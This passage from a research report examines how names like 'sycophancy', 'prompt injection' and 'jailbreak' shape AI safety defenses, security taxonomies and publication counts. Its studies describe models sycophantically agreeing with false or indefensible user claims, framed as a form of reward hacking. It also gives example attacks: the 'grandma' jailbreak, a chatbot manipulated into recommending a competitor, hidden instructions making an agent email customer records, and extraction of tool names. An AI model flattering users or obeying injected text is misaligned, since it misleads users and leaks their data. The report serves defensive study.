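The preference for agreement was modest and often strongest where the user was right. But on false or indefensible claims about morality and relationships, Chatbot Arena's users favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one. This suggests that developers could reduce sycophancy by changing who rates responses and what role the raters play. However, even ratings that reward only justified agreement might teach a model to agree in general.

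Pressure also came from sources other than ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with automated judges whose instructions emphasized values such as empathy and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models whose judges played down those values. The researchers deliberately chose values likely to cause this, so the result shows only that it can happen. In tests of 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question had a larger effect, 6.97 points. That pressure comes from the prompt, so better ratings would not remove it.

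### What counts as sycophancy decides the test

Many researchers define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false claim, so the natural test is whether a model abandons a right answer. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues) records how soon a model gives in and how often it changes its position under continued pressure. *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues) tests ten models in medical conversations with increasingly forceful objections. A developer who uses such tests will try to make models hold firm.

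Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he left his sister's wedding early because he was bored, and asks it to confirm that he did nothing wrong. His question has no right answer for the chatbot to abandon, so a model could pass every factual test and still reassure everyone who sends a message like this.

Myra Cheng and colleagues proposed the term "social sycophancy" in 2025 for excessive protection of a user's self-image. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) describes the five behaviors Cheng's group measured: validating emotions, taking the user's side in a moral conflict, hedging, avoiding direct recommendations, and accepting the user's framing. Cheng's group compared models with people, partly on posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, and the models scored substantially higher on all five. Defenses based on this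 definition need examples of good advice, which are harder to write than examples of correct arithmetic.

They could also make a model needlessly cold, since validating someone's feelings is often appropriate. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, therefore propose three conditions for calling a response sycophantic. The user must give a cue, such as an opinion, the response must move toward it, and this must make the response less sound, for example by leaving out a needed correction. If the chatbot tells the wedding guest that long receptions can be tiring, it may only be kind. If it tells him he was right to leave and never mentions his sister, it meets all three conditions. Li and colleagues have tried their method on only 48 items, so it is unclear how consistently other people could apply it.

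If sycophancy is instead treated as a consumer harm, the remedy may come from the law. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) presents the OpenAI episode to policymakers and enforcers, and compares what companies said with what they did. In December 2025, US attorneys general wrote to AI companies about sycophantic chatbot output. A letter is a warning and does not establish that chatbot flattery breaks any law. But officials who see a consumer harm can ask for audits, company records or warning labels without knowing how to retrain a model. Researchers have tried warning labels on sycophantic systems.

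### Whether anyone feels flattered

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, object that researchers use a word about human relationships without asking people how they perceive the model. In ancient Athens, the word's Greek ancestor came to describe people who used false accusations for personal advantage, so it has long implied a calculating person. Batzner and colleagues found five ways of measuring sycophancy:

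- giving the user or model a persona
- asking "Are you sure?"
- inserting misleading keywords
- showing misleading images
- having another language model judge the responses

None of the reviewed studies measured whether people perceived the output as sycophantic. The review recommends narrower terms, such as "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment", unless researchers measure that perception.

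The objection is fair against the claim that a model flatters people. It matters less when a patient gets a wrong medical answer, because the answer is dangerous whether or not the patient notices the flattery, and unnoticed flattery may even do more harm.

Rehani and colleagues have since built a scale from human judgments. In three studies, 877 participants read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The researchers kept eight of the original statements, grouped into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. The scale distinguished chatbots instructed to flatter users from ones instructed to challenge them. However, the participants were judging someone else's conversation, and people may be worse at recognizing flattery aimed at them.

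The three parts of the scale also call for different fixes. People liked excited chatbots and disliked obsequious ones. A company could lower a chatbot's total score by making it less enthusiastic, without making it any more likely to question bad ideas. Chatbots rated as more sycophantic were also rated as more empathetic, so a crude attempt to remove sycophancy could make a chatbot seem less empathetic too.

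### Agreement and praise inside a model

Studies of models' internal activations also suggest that a single defense may not be enough. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared three behaviors: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. For each behavior, they subtracted a model's average activations without the behavior from its average activations with it. The result is a direction, *w*, that they could add to the activations *h* while the model was running:

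*h*′ = *h* + *αw*

A positive *α* strengthens the behavior and a negative one weakens it. In three models of different sizes, changing one behavior this way had little effect on the other two. In one model, the directions for true and false agreement were almost identical in the early layers but nearly unrelated by layer 25. Developers might therefore be able to reduce false agreement without making a model contradict users who are right. However, a model that stops accepting false sums could still flatter users.

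Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided agreement further into versions based on warmth, approval-seeking and avoiding conflict. The outputs were so similar that a classifier identified the version only 57.8% of the time, yet the activations separated the versions perfectly. The activations still separated 96.7% of cases without the different persona instructions the researchers had used for each version, so those instructions are unlikely to fully explain the result.

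The three versions also shared a dominant direction, and removing the directions specific to each one changed the model's behavior by less than 7%. Each version therefore may not need its own defense, since researchers cannot always use a distinction they detect inside a model to control it.

### From "sycophancy" to "agreeableness bias"

Batzner and colleagues noticed that Lim and Lee had renamed the effect they studied. In August 2024, Lim and Lee's *Measuring Visual Sycophancy in Multimodal Models* studied whether models favor a marked answer in a picture of a multiple-choice question. By October, they were calling the effect "agreeableness bias" instead of "visual sycophancy".

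The effect could be large. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash chose option C 27.75% of the time when nothing was marked and 72.73% when C had a filled-in bubble and colored text. Its accuracy fell from 73.02% to 49.84%. Lim and Lee treated the mark as a sign of what the user wanted, which is why "sycophancy" seemed to fit. But models also became more likely to choose an option when Lim and Lee doubled its text size, which they say does not explicitly suggest the user's intent, so models may simply favor whatever stands out.

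The August version already used "agreeableness bias" in its conclusion for the same results, so the new name did not require a new experiment. The paper's purpose was to measure the effect, not to prevent it. By the renaming test, this is weak evidence that the name only records the work, because there was no defense that the new name could have changed.

The replacement term, "agreeableness bias", is not neutral either, and anyone who adopts it to avoid a human comparison may end up making another one. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), for example, treats agreeableness as a personality trait, measures it with an adapted psychological questionnaire, and studies how it relates to sycophancy.

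### A name that carried a hypothesis

Both the tests for agreement and the training data from Wei and colleagues came after Cotra's essay, so the essay could have had some influence on them. But the worry behind the word is older. Wei and colleagues classify sycophancy as a form of "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, and they cite work on that problem from 2016. Debate between models, one of the remedies that Sharma and colleagues mention, dates from 2018.

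The stated reasons are stronger evidence. Sharma and colleagues cite Cotra's hypothesis that training on human judgments can produce models that exploit those judgments, and set out to test it. If they had classified the same errors as hallucinations, they might have looked for missing facts instead of analyzing what raters preferred. But Cotra's argument guided them, and they could have encountered it under a duller name. Wei and colleagues' design depends even less on the idea of flattery, because they chose training examples according to whether the model could already answer correctly.

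OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy before the withdrawal, but afterward sycophancy could stop a release. The company's public embarrassment explains this change better than the word does, since the word stayed the same. Willison's later post compared the second account to a report on a service outage, with "an AI personality bug" as the incident. Companies write such reports about many kinds of failure, so the response followed an established engineering practice.

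Researchers have mostly used "sycophancy" as one name for several failures, so the term is less useful for comparing two names for one failure. It does show that professions can use the same word and still approach the problem differently, so the word cannot explain those differences. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that computer scientists have largely tried to detect or reduce sycophancy by changing prompts, and often confuse it with hallucination. Human–computer interaction specialists tend to treat it as a design flaw, and communication researchers have treated it as a persuasive tactic. Psychologists have built a rating scale.

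## Security lists: how categories assign defenses

Security organizations publish numbered lists of ways AI systems can fail, and companies use them to decide what to test and fix. Once a failure is listed, its name can lead to a defense even if nobody thinks about the metaphor behind it, because an auditor can ask what a company has done about that item. The lists define "prompt injection" differently, and security specialists disagree about whether it includes jailbreaks.

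### What comes with a category

The best-known list is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which ranks risks to software built on large language models (LLMs). The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, released the first edition in 2023 and later editions for 2025 and 2026. Each entry has an identifier (such as LLM01:2026 for prompt injection), a definition, examples and mitigations, which are measures that reduce the risk.

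Other organizations build on OWASP's entries. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training company's page about one 2026 category, offers three attack scenarios, seven kinds of prevention, a check for testers and a practice lab. Respan, which sells testing software, labels the faults it finds with OWASP identifiers and gives each agent a letter grade that a developer can use to block a release. CrowdStrike, a security company, uses OWASP's names so that teams can match them to their own controls and risk registers.

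Respan says that auditors and large customers treat OWASP's lists as a baseline, although the lists have no legal force. Respan sells tests, so it has a reason to stress the lists' importance, but OWASP also encourages this use. In September 2026, it promoted a "crosswalk" that connects its guidance to compliance frameworks (OWASP, 2026).

The identifiers can also cause confusion because their meanings change between editions. In the 2025 list, LLM06 was Excessive Agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. In the 2026 list, LLM06 is Unbounded Consumption, the uncontrolled use of expensive computing. If a customer's questionnaire refers to "LLM06" without a name or year, one supplier might describe its model's permissions and another its spending limits. This mistake is easy to make because OWASP's main web page for the list still showed the 2025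 entries in November 2026, according to DeepStrike.

### Four definitions of prompt injection

Three other catalogs cover prompt injection. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, maintains two of them. ATLAS lists what attackers do to AI systems, and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists flaws in software. The third is AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning published by NIST, the US standards agency. It is separate from the NIST guidance that uses the word "confabulation".

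| Catalog | What it classifies | Prompt injection, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, LLM01 | Risks to an application | Input changes the model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' techniques | An attacker writes prompts that make the model act in unintended ways |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Attacks on machine learning | An attacker exploits the mixing of untrusted input with a prompt from a more trusted party |
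| CWE-1427 | Flaws in software | A program builds prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to tell outside input from the developer's instructions |

Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarize an email that ends with "Please reply in French", and the summary comes out in French. Nobody attacked the assistant, so this is not an attack technique under ATLAS or NIST. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* explains that OWASP's definition covers input from legitimate users as well as malicious ones, so the incident does fit that definition. Under CWE, the flaw was in the program before the email arrived. A security team watching for attackers might therefore ignore the incident, while a programmer checking code for known weaknesses would have something to fix.

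CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", also has a remedy in its title, which follows the pattern of CWE's older injection entries, including the one for SQL injection. Neutralizing input means making it harmless before using it. A program can do this to a quotation mark in a database command, but a prompt has no fixed set of dangerous characters. Reviewers know the older entries well. A public database maintained by GCVE links 10,777 vulnerabilities to CWE-74, the general entry for injection. Someone used to those records will probably look first for missing input checks, the habit Britain's NCSC warned about when it rejected the comparison with SQL injection.

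*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) found that the NIST, ATLAS and OWASP schemes share little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection. It also surveyed more than 20 public prompt-injection datasets and found that none used a standard set of attack categories. A company that tests its product on two of these datasets may therefore have trouble telling whether the second covers anything new.

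### Whether a jailbreak is a prompt injection

OWASP's 2025 list treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the attacker makes the model disregard its safety rules entirely. *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs Track 1* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reverses this, calling prompt injections "a specialized subset of jailbreak attacks". The paper reports on a competition in which teams automated jailbreaks, so jailbreaking was the natural starting category.

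Damianakis and Psounis argue that jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap, but neither is a type of the other. They define a jailbreak by its goal and target: it attacks a model's safety training to get content the model was trained to refuse. They define prompt injection by how it works: an attacker's text overrides an application's or user's instructions, so there is no injection without such instructions to override. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* also calls them "two distinct techniques", though each can help the other succeed.

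Willison made the same distinction in 2024 and gave a practical reason for it. He said some developers took "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, assumed that the worst result was an embarrassing screenshot, and ignored the risk to their users' data. If he was right, confusing the names made these developers less likely to build any defense.

A phone company might instruct its support chatbot to recommend only the company's own plans. A customer might then type a message that gets the chatbot to recommend a competitor.

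| Scheme | What the customer did | Defenses it points to |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, 2025 | Prompt injection, but not a jailbreak | Safeguards in the system prompt and in the handling of input |
| Jia and colleagues | A jailbreak, because the answer violates an operational guideline | Content filters, analysis of meaning, and checks on the model's alignment |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Prompt injection, but not a jailbreak | Training the model to rank instructions, marking untrusted text, detectors, and limits on what an agent can do |
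| CWE-1427 | Exploited a flaw in how the company built the prompt | Cleaning the input and marking it as untrusted |

ATLAS and NIST would also classify this as prompt injection. The scheme from Jia and colleagues leads to the least suitable defense, since a filter for harmful content isn't designed to block a polite recommendation of a phone plan. But they wrote their definitions for a contest about offensive, violent and illegal output, not as advice for support chatbots.

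Suppose a model has no system prompt and someone sends it the "grandma" request, which asks it to play a dead grandmother who used to recite forbidden instructions at bedtime. Damianakis and Psounis call this a jailbreak, not an injection, and name classifiers that screen for harmful content as the matching defense. OWASP's 2025 list would classify it as prompt injection, but would not assign it the same defense as the phone-plan attack. *LLM01:2025 プロンプトインジェクション (Prompt Injection)*, a Japanese translation of the entry, recommends safeguards in the system prompt and input handling against injection in general, but says that preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms.

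Damianakis and Psounis disagree with OWASP about the names but agree that the two attacks need different defenses. This agreement despite the different names is evidence against the idea that names shape which defenses get built. The division of labor between companies explains the agreement better. The phone company can rewrite its system prompt and check its input, but if it rents a model from another company, it usually cannot change the model's safety training.

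The definition matters more when researchers collect data. Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 datasets into a corpus of 444,498 attack instructions and left out collections of harmful requests that came without any instructions to override. They kept methods that began as jailbreaks, such as giving the model a persona, if attackers also used them in injections. A developer who trained a detector on this corpus would need other data to make it useful against jailbreaks, because the corpus contains few plain harmful requests.

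### Dividing prompt injection into smaller categories

Damianakis and Psounis also propose a taxonomy, PIAtlas, that sorts injected text by how the attacker constructed it. An attack can change the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily an inspector can read it, the reason to comply, the imagined situation, or the form of the response. Where the text appears and what the attacker wants don't affect the classification. They found that attacks usually combine several techniques, and that attackers in one competition favored methods that common benchmarks underrepresent.

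In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) consider this kind of classification incomplete, because whether a sentence such as "Send the completed report to the address below" is an attack depends on what the user asked the agent to do. Chang and colleagues, some at Microsoft's Security Response Center, therefore classify the injected text together with the user's task and the receiving system.

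They use nine dimensions with two categories each. The table gives six of them.

| Dimension | Categories | Effect on defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Untrusted or trusted | Restrictions on outside email do not stop an attacker inside the organization |
| Fragmentation | One payload or several | A filter that checks each input separately can miss an attack split between two web pages |
| Visibility | Visible or hidden | A person cannot reject text that the screen does not show |
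| Interpretability | Plain or encoded | The agent may understand an encoding that the detector does not |
| Condition | Always active or waiting for a trigger | A check may find nothing because the trigger has not occurred |
| Agent's state | Unchanged or modified | An instruction saved in memory requires controls on what the agent stores and reuses |

The other three concern whether the injection is related to the user's topic, whether it changes which tools the agent chooses or only the content it produces, and whether it disrupts the original task. An on-topic injection that lets the agent finish its work is probably the hardest for a user to notice.

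This scheme covers only indirect injection, so it excludes the phone-plan attack. In Chang and colleagues' terms, the customer is the user, whose own messages set the task.

Chang and colleagues then classified the test cases in nine benchmarks. Nine dimensions form 36 pairs, each with four combinations of categories, for a total of 144. Together, the benchmarks left 13% of these combinations (about 19) untested. A defense could do well on all nine benchmarks and still face an untested kind of attack. When the researchers modified 40 cases from AgentDojo, the benchmark of office-style tasks, some of the new versions succeeded where the originals had failed.

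These categories could influence later defenses by making such gaps easier to find. But Chang and colleagues also chose the categories to fit differences between existing defenses, which reverses the order that the steering account predicts. They included a dimension only if it affected what a defense could cover, for example whether an existing defense could address the attack or what information it would need.

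### When votes and incidents disagree

OWASP ranked its earlier lists by asking practitioners what mattered most. For the edition of August 3, 2026, it also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It built classifiers to sort the records, but about 14% lacked enough detail, leaving 6,639. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to affect the ranking.

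The vote counted for 75% of the result and the incidents for 25%. If each produces a score from 0 to 100, the combined score is:

score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

In an invented example, a category that scores 95 with voters and 10 on incidents gets a total of 73.75. One that scores 70 with voters and 80 on incidents gets 72.5 and ranks lower, although it causes far more recorded harm. OWASP's project leaders preferred this balance because they did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners.

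Prompt injection stayed in first place, but it would have fallen out of the top ten if the ranking had used incidents alone. The report explains, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". OWASP calls this the "defense effect", according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

The explanation is plausible, but the incident count cannot confirm it. A low count fits both a serious risk with good defenses and a risk that voters have overestimated, and a high count would also have justified first place. Adaptive attackers succeeded in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, so defenses alone are less likely to explain the low count. Perhaps few real attackers try that hard, or companies limit the damage so well that a successful injection never becomes an incident.

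At least three other explanations are possible:

- **Reputation.** Prompt injection has been first in every edition since 2023. Practitioners who learned the field from OWASP's list may vote for what the list taught them to worry about.
- **Under-reporting.** A company can fix an injection in its own online service without publishing a record. A victim may also never learn that a hidden instruction caused a leak.
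- **Misclassification.** Suppose a hidden instruction makes an agent email customer records to a stranger. The incident could count as Prompt Injection by its cause, Sensitive Information Disclosure by its result, or Excessive Agency because the agent had permission to send the email. If the classifiers favor results over causes, the count for prompt injection will be too low.

Someone could test the last explanation by having people read a sample of the incidents and label every category that applies. Under-reporting is harder to measure, but there is evidence that attackers keep trying. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, and a Google measurement in which malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. These figures count attempts and do not show how many succeeded.

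Misinformation had the opposite pattern. Voters put it near the bottom and the incident records put it near the top, the widest gap on the list. The combined ranking moved it from ninth to seventh. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* suggests that security practitioners expect risks to come from attackers, whereas misinformation needs no attacker. The mix of sources may also have contributed to the gap, since a database of AI harms is more likely than a vulnerability database to include a wrong answer that hurt someone.

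The difference fits the view that a name matters because of the community it attracts. The voters work on security, and they ranked prompt injection, a security attack, first and false output near the bottom. A company that budgets in the order of the list would therefore spend more on defending against prompt injection and less on preventing false output than if it went by the incidents alone. Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third partly because both the vote and the incidents supported a higher rank.

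### The same name with different advice

OWASP has kept the name "prompt injection" since 2023, but its advice has changed emphasis. The 2023 entry began by recommending limits on the model's access to other systems. The 2025 entry still recommended such limits, but its first recommendation was to constrain the model's behavior through its system prompt. The 2026 report assumes that some attacks will succeed against any model, and advises developers to design the surrounding system so that these attacks do no serious damage.

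Wilson told ReversingLabs that prompt injection had at first seemed comparable to SQL injection, a problem careful developers could largely avoid, but that this assumption had proved false. The recommendation to contain damage was therefore partly a reaction against the comparison in the name. But OWASP's list had included containment from the beginning, so the comparison did not keep OWASP from recommending it.

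Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he agreed with the principle behind the new emphasis but expected companies to respond by adding more approval steps and rules. He thinks nobody can approve an agent's behavior in advance because it differs from one run to the next, and he would prefer systems that detect failures quickly and adapt. An agent with restricted access would also be less able to repair its own faults. But fast detection would not recover data that has already reached a stranger, so a company with private records still needs some firm limits on where an agent can send them.

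### Overreliance becomes Misinformation

OWASP has renamed several categories, which makes its lists unusually useful for the renaming test. Its 2023 list included Overreliance, a fault in how people used a model's output. OWASP renamed this category Misinformation for 2025, and Respan notes that the change moved the focus from the user to the output.

The recommended defenses changed little between the 2023 and 2025 entries, even though the old name described a failure by users and the new name a failure of the model. Both entries recommended checking output against trusted sources, fine-tuning the model, validating answers automatically, warning people about the model's limits and designing interfaces that encourage careful use. The 2025 entry added retrieval at the top of the list, which fits the new name, and training for users, which fits the old name better.

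The 2026 entry has the same name but covers a broader problem. A model's output can now trigger a payment or change a program without anyone reading it, so a wrong answer can lead directly to a wrong action. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP recommends grounding output in authoritative, current sources and having the model verify claims before acting. OWASP added the second recommendation in response to the growth of agents.

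### System Prompt Leakage becomes Hidden Context Exposure

The 2025 list included System Prompt Leakage, in which an attacker gets a model to reveal the instructions its developer wrote. In 2026, OWASP renamed the category Hidden Context Exposure and extended it to everything an application puts in the prompt without showing the user, including retrieved documents and descriptions of the model's tools.

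| OWASP's advice under System Prompt Leakage | SecureFlag's advice under Hidden Context Exposure |
|---|---|
| Keep passwords and other secrets out of the system prompt | Keep them out of all hidden context, including tool definitions |
| Do not rely on the system prompt to enforce strict rules | Do not rely on any hidden context to enforce them |
| Put safeguards outside the model | The same |
| Enforce permissions independently of the model | The same |
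| | Give the model only the tools and parameters that each task needs, and keep details about authorization out of their descriptions |

SecureFlag also recommends logging and rate limits, which help against many kinds of attack. The last row of the table is more specific to the new category. Suppose an attacker gets a support agent to list its tools, including one called "issue_refund". The attacker now knows which tool to target, without having obtained a password or read the system prompt. A company that checked only for system prompt leaks could miss this, but the new category gives companies a reason to test for it.

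Among the renamed categories, this is the best evidence that a name can change a defense, because the broader name brought tool descriptions into the check. The evidence is still weak, since agents had become much more common by 2026 and developers had more tool descriptions to protect, whatever the category was called. The principle behind the advice also stayed the same. OWASP had already told developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret, and it now tells them to assume attackers can discover any hidden context, according to SC Media.

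### From denial of service to cost

Model Denial of Service, a 2023 category about attackers who overload a system, became Unbounded Consumption in 2025, when OWASP broadened it to include running up a victim's bill. By 2026, OWASP was recommending spending caps and token-based controls, because limiting the number of requests does not help much if a single request can be very expensive. The new name was broad enough to include these controls. But models that generate long chains of reasoning or call many tools had also made each request more expensive, so operators had good reason to cap spending regardless of the category's name.

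OWASP merged Model Theft into Unbounded Consumption in 2025. Quotas can slow down someone who copies a model by asking it millions of questions, but they cannot stop someone who steals the model file. The merged entry therefore kept access controls for stored models, even though its title mentions only consumption.

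## What counts of research papers show

The history of each name so far rests on a few papers and products, which may not be typical. Bibliometric studies cover a field more evenly because they use statistics to analyze publications in bulk. They show that research on language model faults has grown very quickly and that human-like wording has become more common. But they count papers about faults rather than the defenses built under each name, so they cannot show whether names influenced the defenses.

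### How researchers map a field

The simplest method is a keyword search. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models*, searched the Web of Science database for papers that mentioned language models or generative AI along with a word beginning with "trust" or "ethic". After removing duplicates and irrelevant results, they had 2,006 papers. They describe recent lists of trustworthiness principles as "a rebranded set" of older AI ethics principles. They could search for both names because they knew both, whereas a search for "trust" alone could have made a renamed topic look new. The database also adds keywords taken from the titles in a paper's reference list, so a paper can match a word that its authors never used.

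Co-word analysis counts how often pairs of keywords appear in the same papers, then groups words that often occur together. *Knowledge discovery via multidimensional science maps* (2014) explains that this can detect a new topic sooner than co-citation analysis, which groups papers that later authors cite together. However, co-word analysis treats each word as if it meant the same thing in every paper. Leydesdorff (1997), in *Why Words and Co-words Cannot Map the Development of the Sciences*, tested this assumption on 17 articles about one slime mold. The words in each article fell into theoretical, observational and methodological groups, but 39 of the 95 words beginning with "A", including technical terms such as "ATP", changed groups between articles. "Hallucination" has an even less stable meaning, as the audits of its definitions found.

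Topic clustering software converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content have similar numbers, and then groups the texts. It can put two papers together even if they use different names for the same fault, although the names still affect the numbers. ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* describes a map that also uses citations, grouping papers that often cite each other and have similar titles and abstracts. Its cluster on the security and safety of language models is rated as growing faster than 99.97% of clusters. Such a cluster can include papers that use different names for a fault, but its growth rate does not show what kinds of defenses they propose.

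Keyword maps of language-model security have the same limitation. Singh and Gupta (2026), in *Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, analyzed 410 papers and found rapid growth after 2023, with jailbreaks and adversarial threats at the center of the field and data leakage in a smaller niche. A keyword is central on such a map if it often appears alongside many others. "Jailbreak" could be central because researchers choose topics based on the word or because they add it to papers they would have written anyway.

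### A survey of 14,648 papers on limitations

Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed count in *LLLMs*. They collected 245,835 papers dated from January 2022 to March 2025. Of these, 18,578 came from leading conferences and a journal, mostly in natural language processing. They call this group "ACL", after the field's main association, although it also includes a general machine-learning conference. The other 227,257 came from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review.

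They selected and grouped the papers in four steps:

1. They kept papers whose title or abstract contained at least one of 90 keywords, such as "LLM" or "prompt engineering". This left 64,110.
2. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, rated how fully each abstract discussed the limitations of language models, from 0 to 5. On 445 papers that people had also rated, it agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other.
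3. They kept the 14,648 papers rated 3 or higher, of which 2,387 were from ACL and 12,261 from arXiv. Llama extracted the passages about limitations, and GPT-4o added phrases describing them.
4. They grouped the passages in two ways. A clustering program assigned each paper to at most one topic. Separately, a language model proposed topics and wrote a yes-or-no question for each, and Llama applied every question to every paper, so a paper could have several topics.

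According to Kostikova and colleagues, the share of language-model papers about limitations rose from about 10% in early 2022 to about a third by 2025. Overall, they rank reasoning as the most studied limitation, followed by generalization (coping with unfamiliar tasks or data), hallucination, bias and security. The table uses the question method and gives each topic's share of all language-model papers.

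| Limitation | ACL, 2022 → 2024 | arXiv, 2022 → 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 5.5% → 8.9% | 5.2% → 7.1% |
| Generalization | 3.9% → 8.6% | 5.9% → 5.8% |
| Hallucination | 3.2% → 7.2% | 1.3% → 4.6% |
| Bias and fairness | 2.3% → 3.7% | 3.7% → 4.3% |
| Security risks | 1.2% → 3.5% | 1.0% → 3.8% |

The ranking of topics depends partly on the method. Among ACL papers, reasoning ranked first under both methods. Among arXiv papers, the clustering program ranked social bias first, with 16.8% of limitation papers, followed by security with 15.9% and reasoning with 10.9%. The question method instead ranked trustworthiness, a very broad topic, ahead of reasoning.

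Most of the increases in the table reflect the growth of limitation research as a whole, so Kostikova and colleagues also tested whether each topic's share of limitation papers rose or fell steadily. With the question method, the only significant trend in ACL was a rise in the share of papers on problems with long inputs. In arXiv, the shares for security, alignment, knowledge editing and multimodality (combining text with images or other media) rose significantly. Generalization fell from around 35% of limitation papers to 20%, and bias from nearly 25% to about 13%. Hallucination's rise in arXiv was significant with the clustering method but not with the question method. ACL may look more stable partly because it has far fewer papers, which makes trends harder to detect.

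The two collections also draw on different communities. Papers on security risks made up 57.7% of the limitation papers filed mainly under cryptography and security on arXiv, but only 10.8% of those filed mainly under machine learning. This fits the idea that a fault's name matters because of the community it attracts, but security specialists would probably write about security whatever the attacks were called.

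### How far the hallucination count depends on the word

The survey includes tables of the most common words in each cluster, which show how closely some topics depend on a single name.

| Cluster | Most common word | Papers with the word, ACL | Papers with the word, arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | "hallucination" | 73% | 95% |
| Social bias | "bias" | 93% | 41% |
| Reasoning | "reasoning" | 27% | 58% |
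| Security risks | "vulnerability" | 43% | 52% |

Almost every paper in arXiv's hallucination cluster contains the word "hallucination", while papers in the security cluster use a wider range of terms. "Jailbreak" appears in only 11% of the security cluster's ACL papers and 16% of its arXiv papers. These figures include phrases that GPT-4o added. If a passage described a summary with unsupported claims, GPT-4o might have added "hallucination" even if the authors had avoided the word. Such additions could help the survey find relevant papers that use other terms, but they make the percentages an unreliable guide to which terms the authors chose.

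The question method depends less on the name. For ACL, its question about hallucination asked whether a passage described models producing false information, describing things that do not exist or departing from their context. The question did not contain the word "hallucination". Kostikova and colleagues compared the two methods with the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of papers in both sets by the number in at least one:

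*J* = |*X* ∩ *Y*| / |*X* ∪ *Y*|

For hallucination, the overlap was 0.429 in ACL and 0.477 in arXiv. The sets differ in size, which limits how high the overlap can be. The survey's yearly figures for ACL imply that roughly 500 papers fit the description and somewhat more than 200 were in the cluster. Even if every paper in the cluster had fit the description, the overlap would have been only about 0.46. Nearly all of the cluster's papers therefore fit the description, but more than half of the papers that fit it were outside the cluster. Some of their authors may have used other names for hallucination. Other papers may have been about hallucination in, say, reasoning problems, and the clustering program could assign each paper only one topic.

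The apparent growth also depends on the counting method. Between 2022 and 2024, hallucination's share of ACL's language-model papers more than doubled by description, from 3.2% to 7.2%, and more than quadrupled by cluster, from 0.8% to 3.7%. This may be because the word spread faster than research on the fault. But the cluster contained only about ten papers in 2022, and the comparison is rough because clustering gives each paper only one topic.

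The keyword filter introduces another bias. Its list includes "hallucination", "jailbreak" and "injection attacks", but not "confabulation" or "sycophancy". These omissions probably excluded few papers, since most papers on those subjects also mention "LLMs" or "language models". Still, a paper about hallucination in image captions could have passed the filter on that word alone, but would have needed another keyword if it had called the fault "confabulation".

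Neither method produced a separate topic for sycophancy, and both put jailbreaks and prompt injection under security. The survey's counts therefore cannot be used to compare the names this report has followed for those faults. Kostikova and colleagues acknowledge they may have undercounted limitations that authors discuss in "non-standard terminology". They also caution that their counts measure researchers' attention rather than how serious a fault is. The two can differ, as OWASP found when it compared votes with incidents.

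### Measuring human-like wording

Ibrahim and Cheng counted wording instead of topics. They used AnthroScore, a measure that Cheng had developed earlier with other colleagues. The software takes a sentence about a model, system or network and replaces that term with a blank. RoBERTa, a language model that can fill in blanks, then estimates how likely each pronoun is to fit. The score is:

*A* = log [ (*P*(he) + *P*(she)) / *P*(it) ]

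A positive score means a human pronoun fits better than "it". Suppose RoBERTa gives "he" a probability of 0.02, "she" 0.01 and "it" 0.02. The ratio is 1.5 and the score is about 0.41, so the sentence counts as human-like. If "it" had a probability of 0.30 instead, the score would be about −2.3. Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract as human-like if at least one of its sentences had a positive score.

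They applied this test to 158,847 computer science papers from arXiv. The share of human-like abstracts rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers that mentioned large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. In the older ACL Anthology, it rose from 5% to 11% between 2007 and 2022. Rates in the Anthology were highest in research on interpretability, ethics and dialogue, and lowest in traditional subjects such as syntax.

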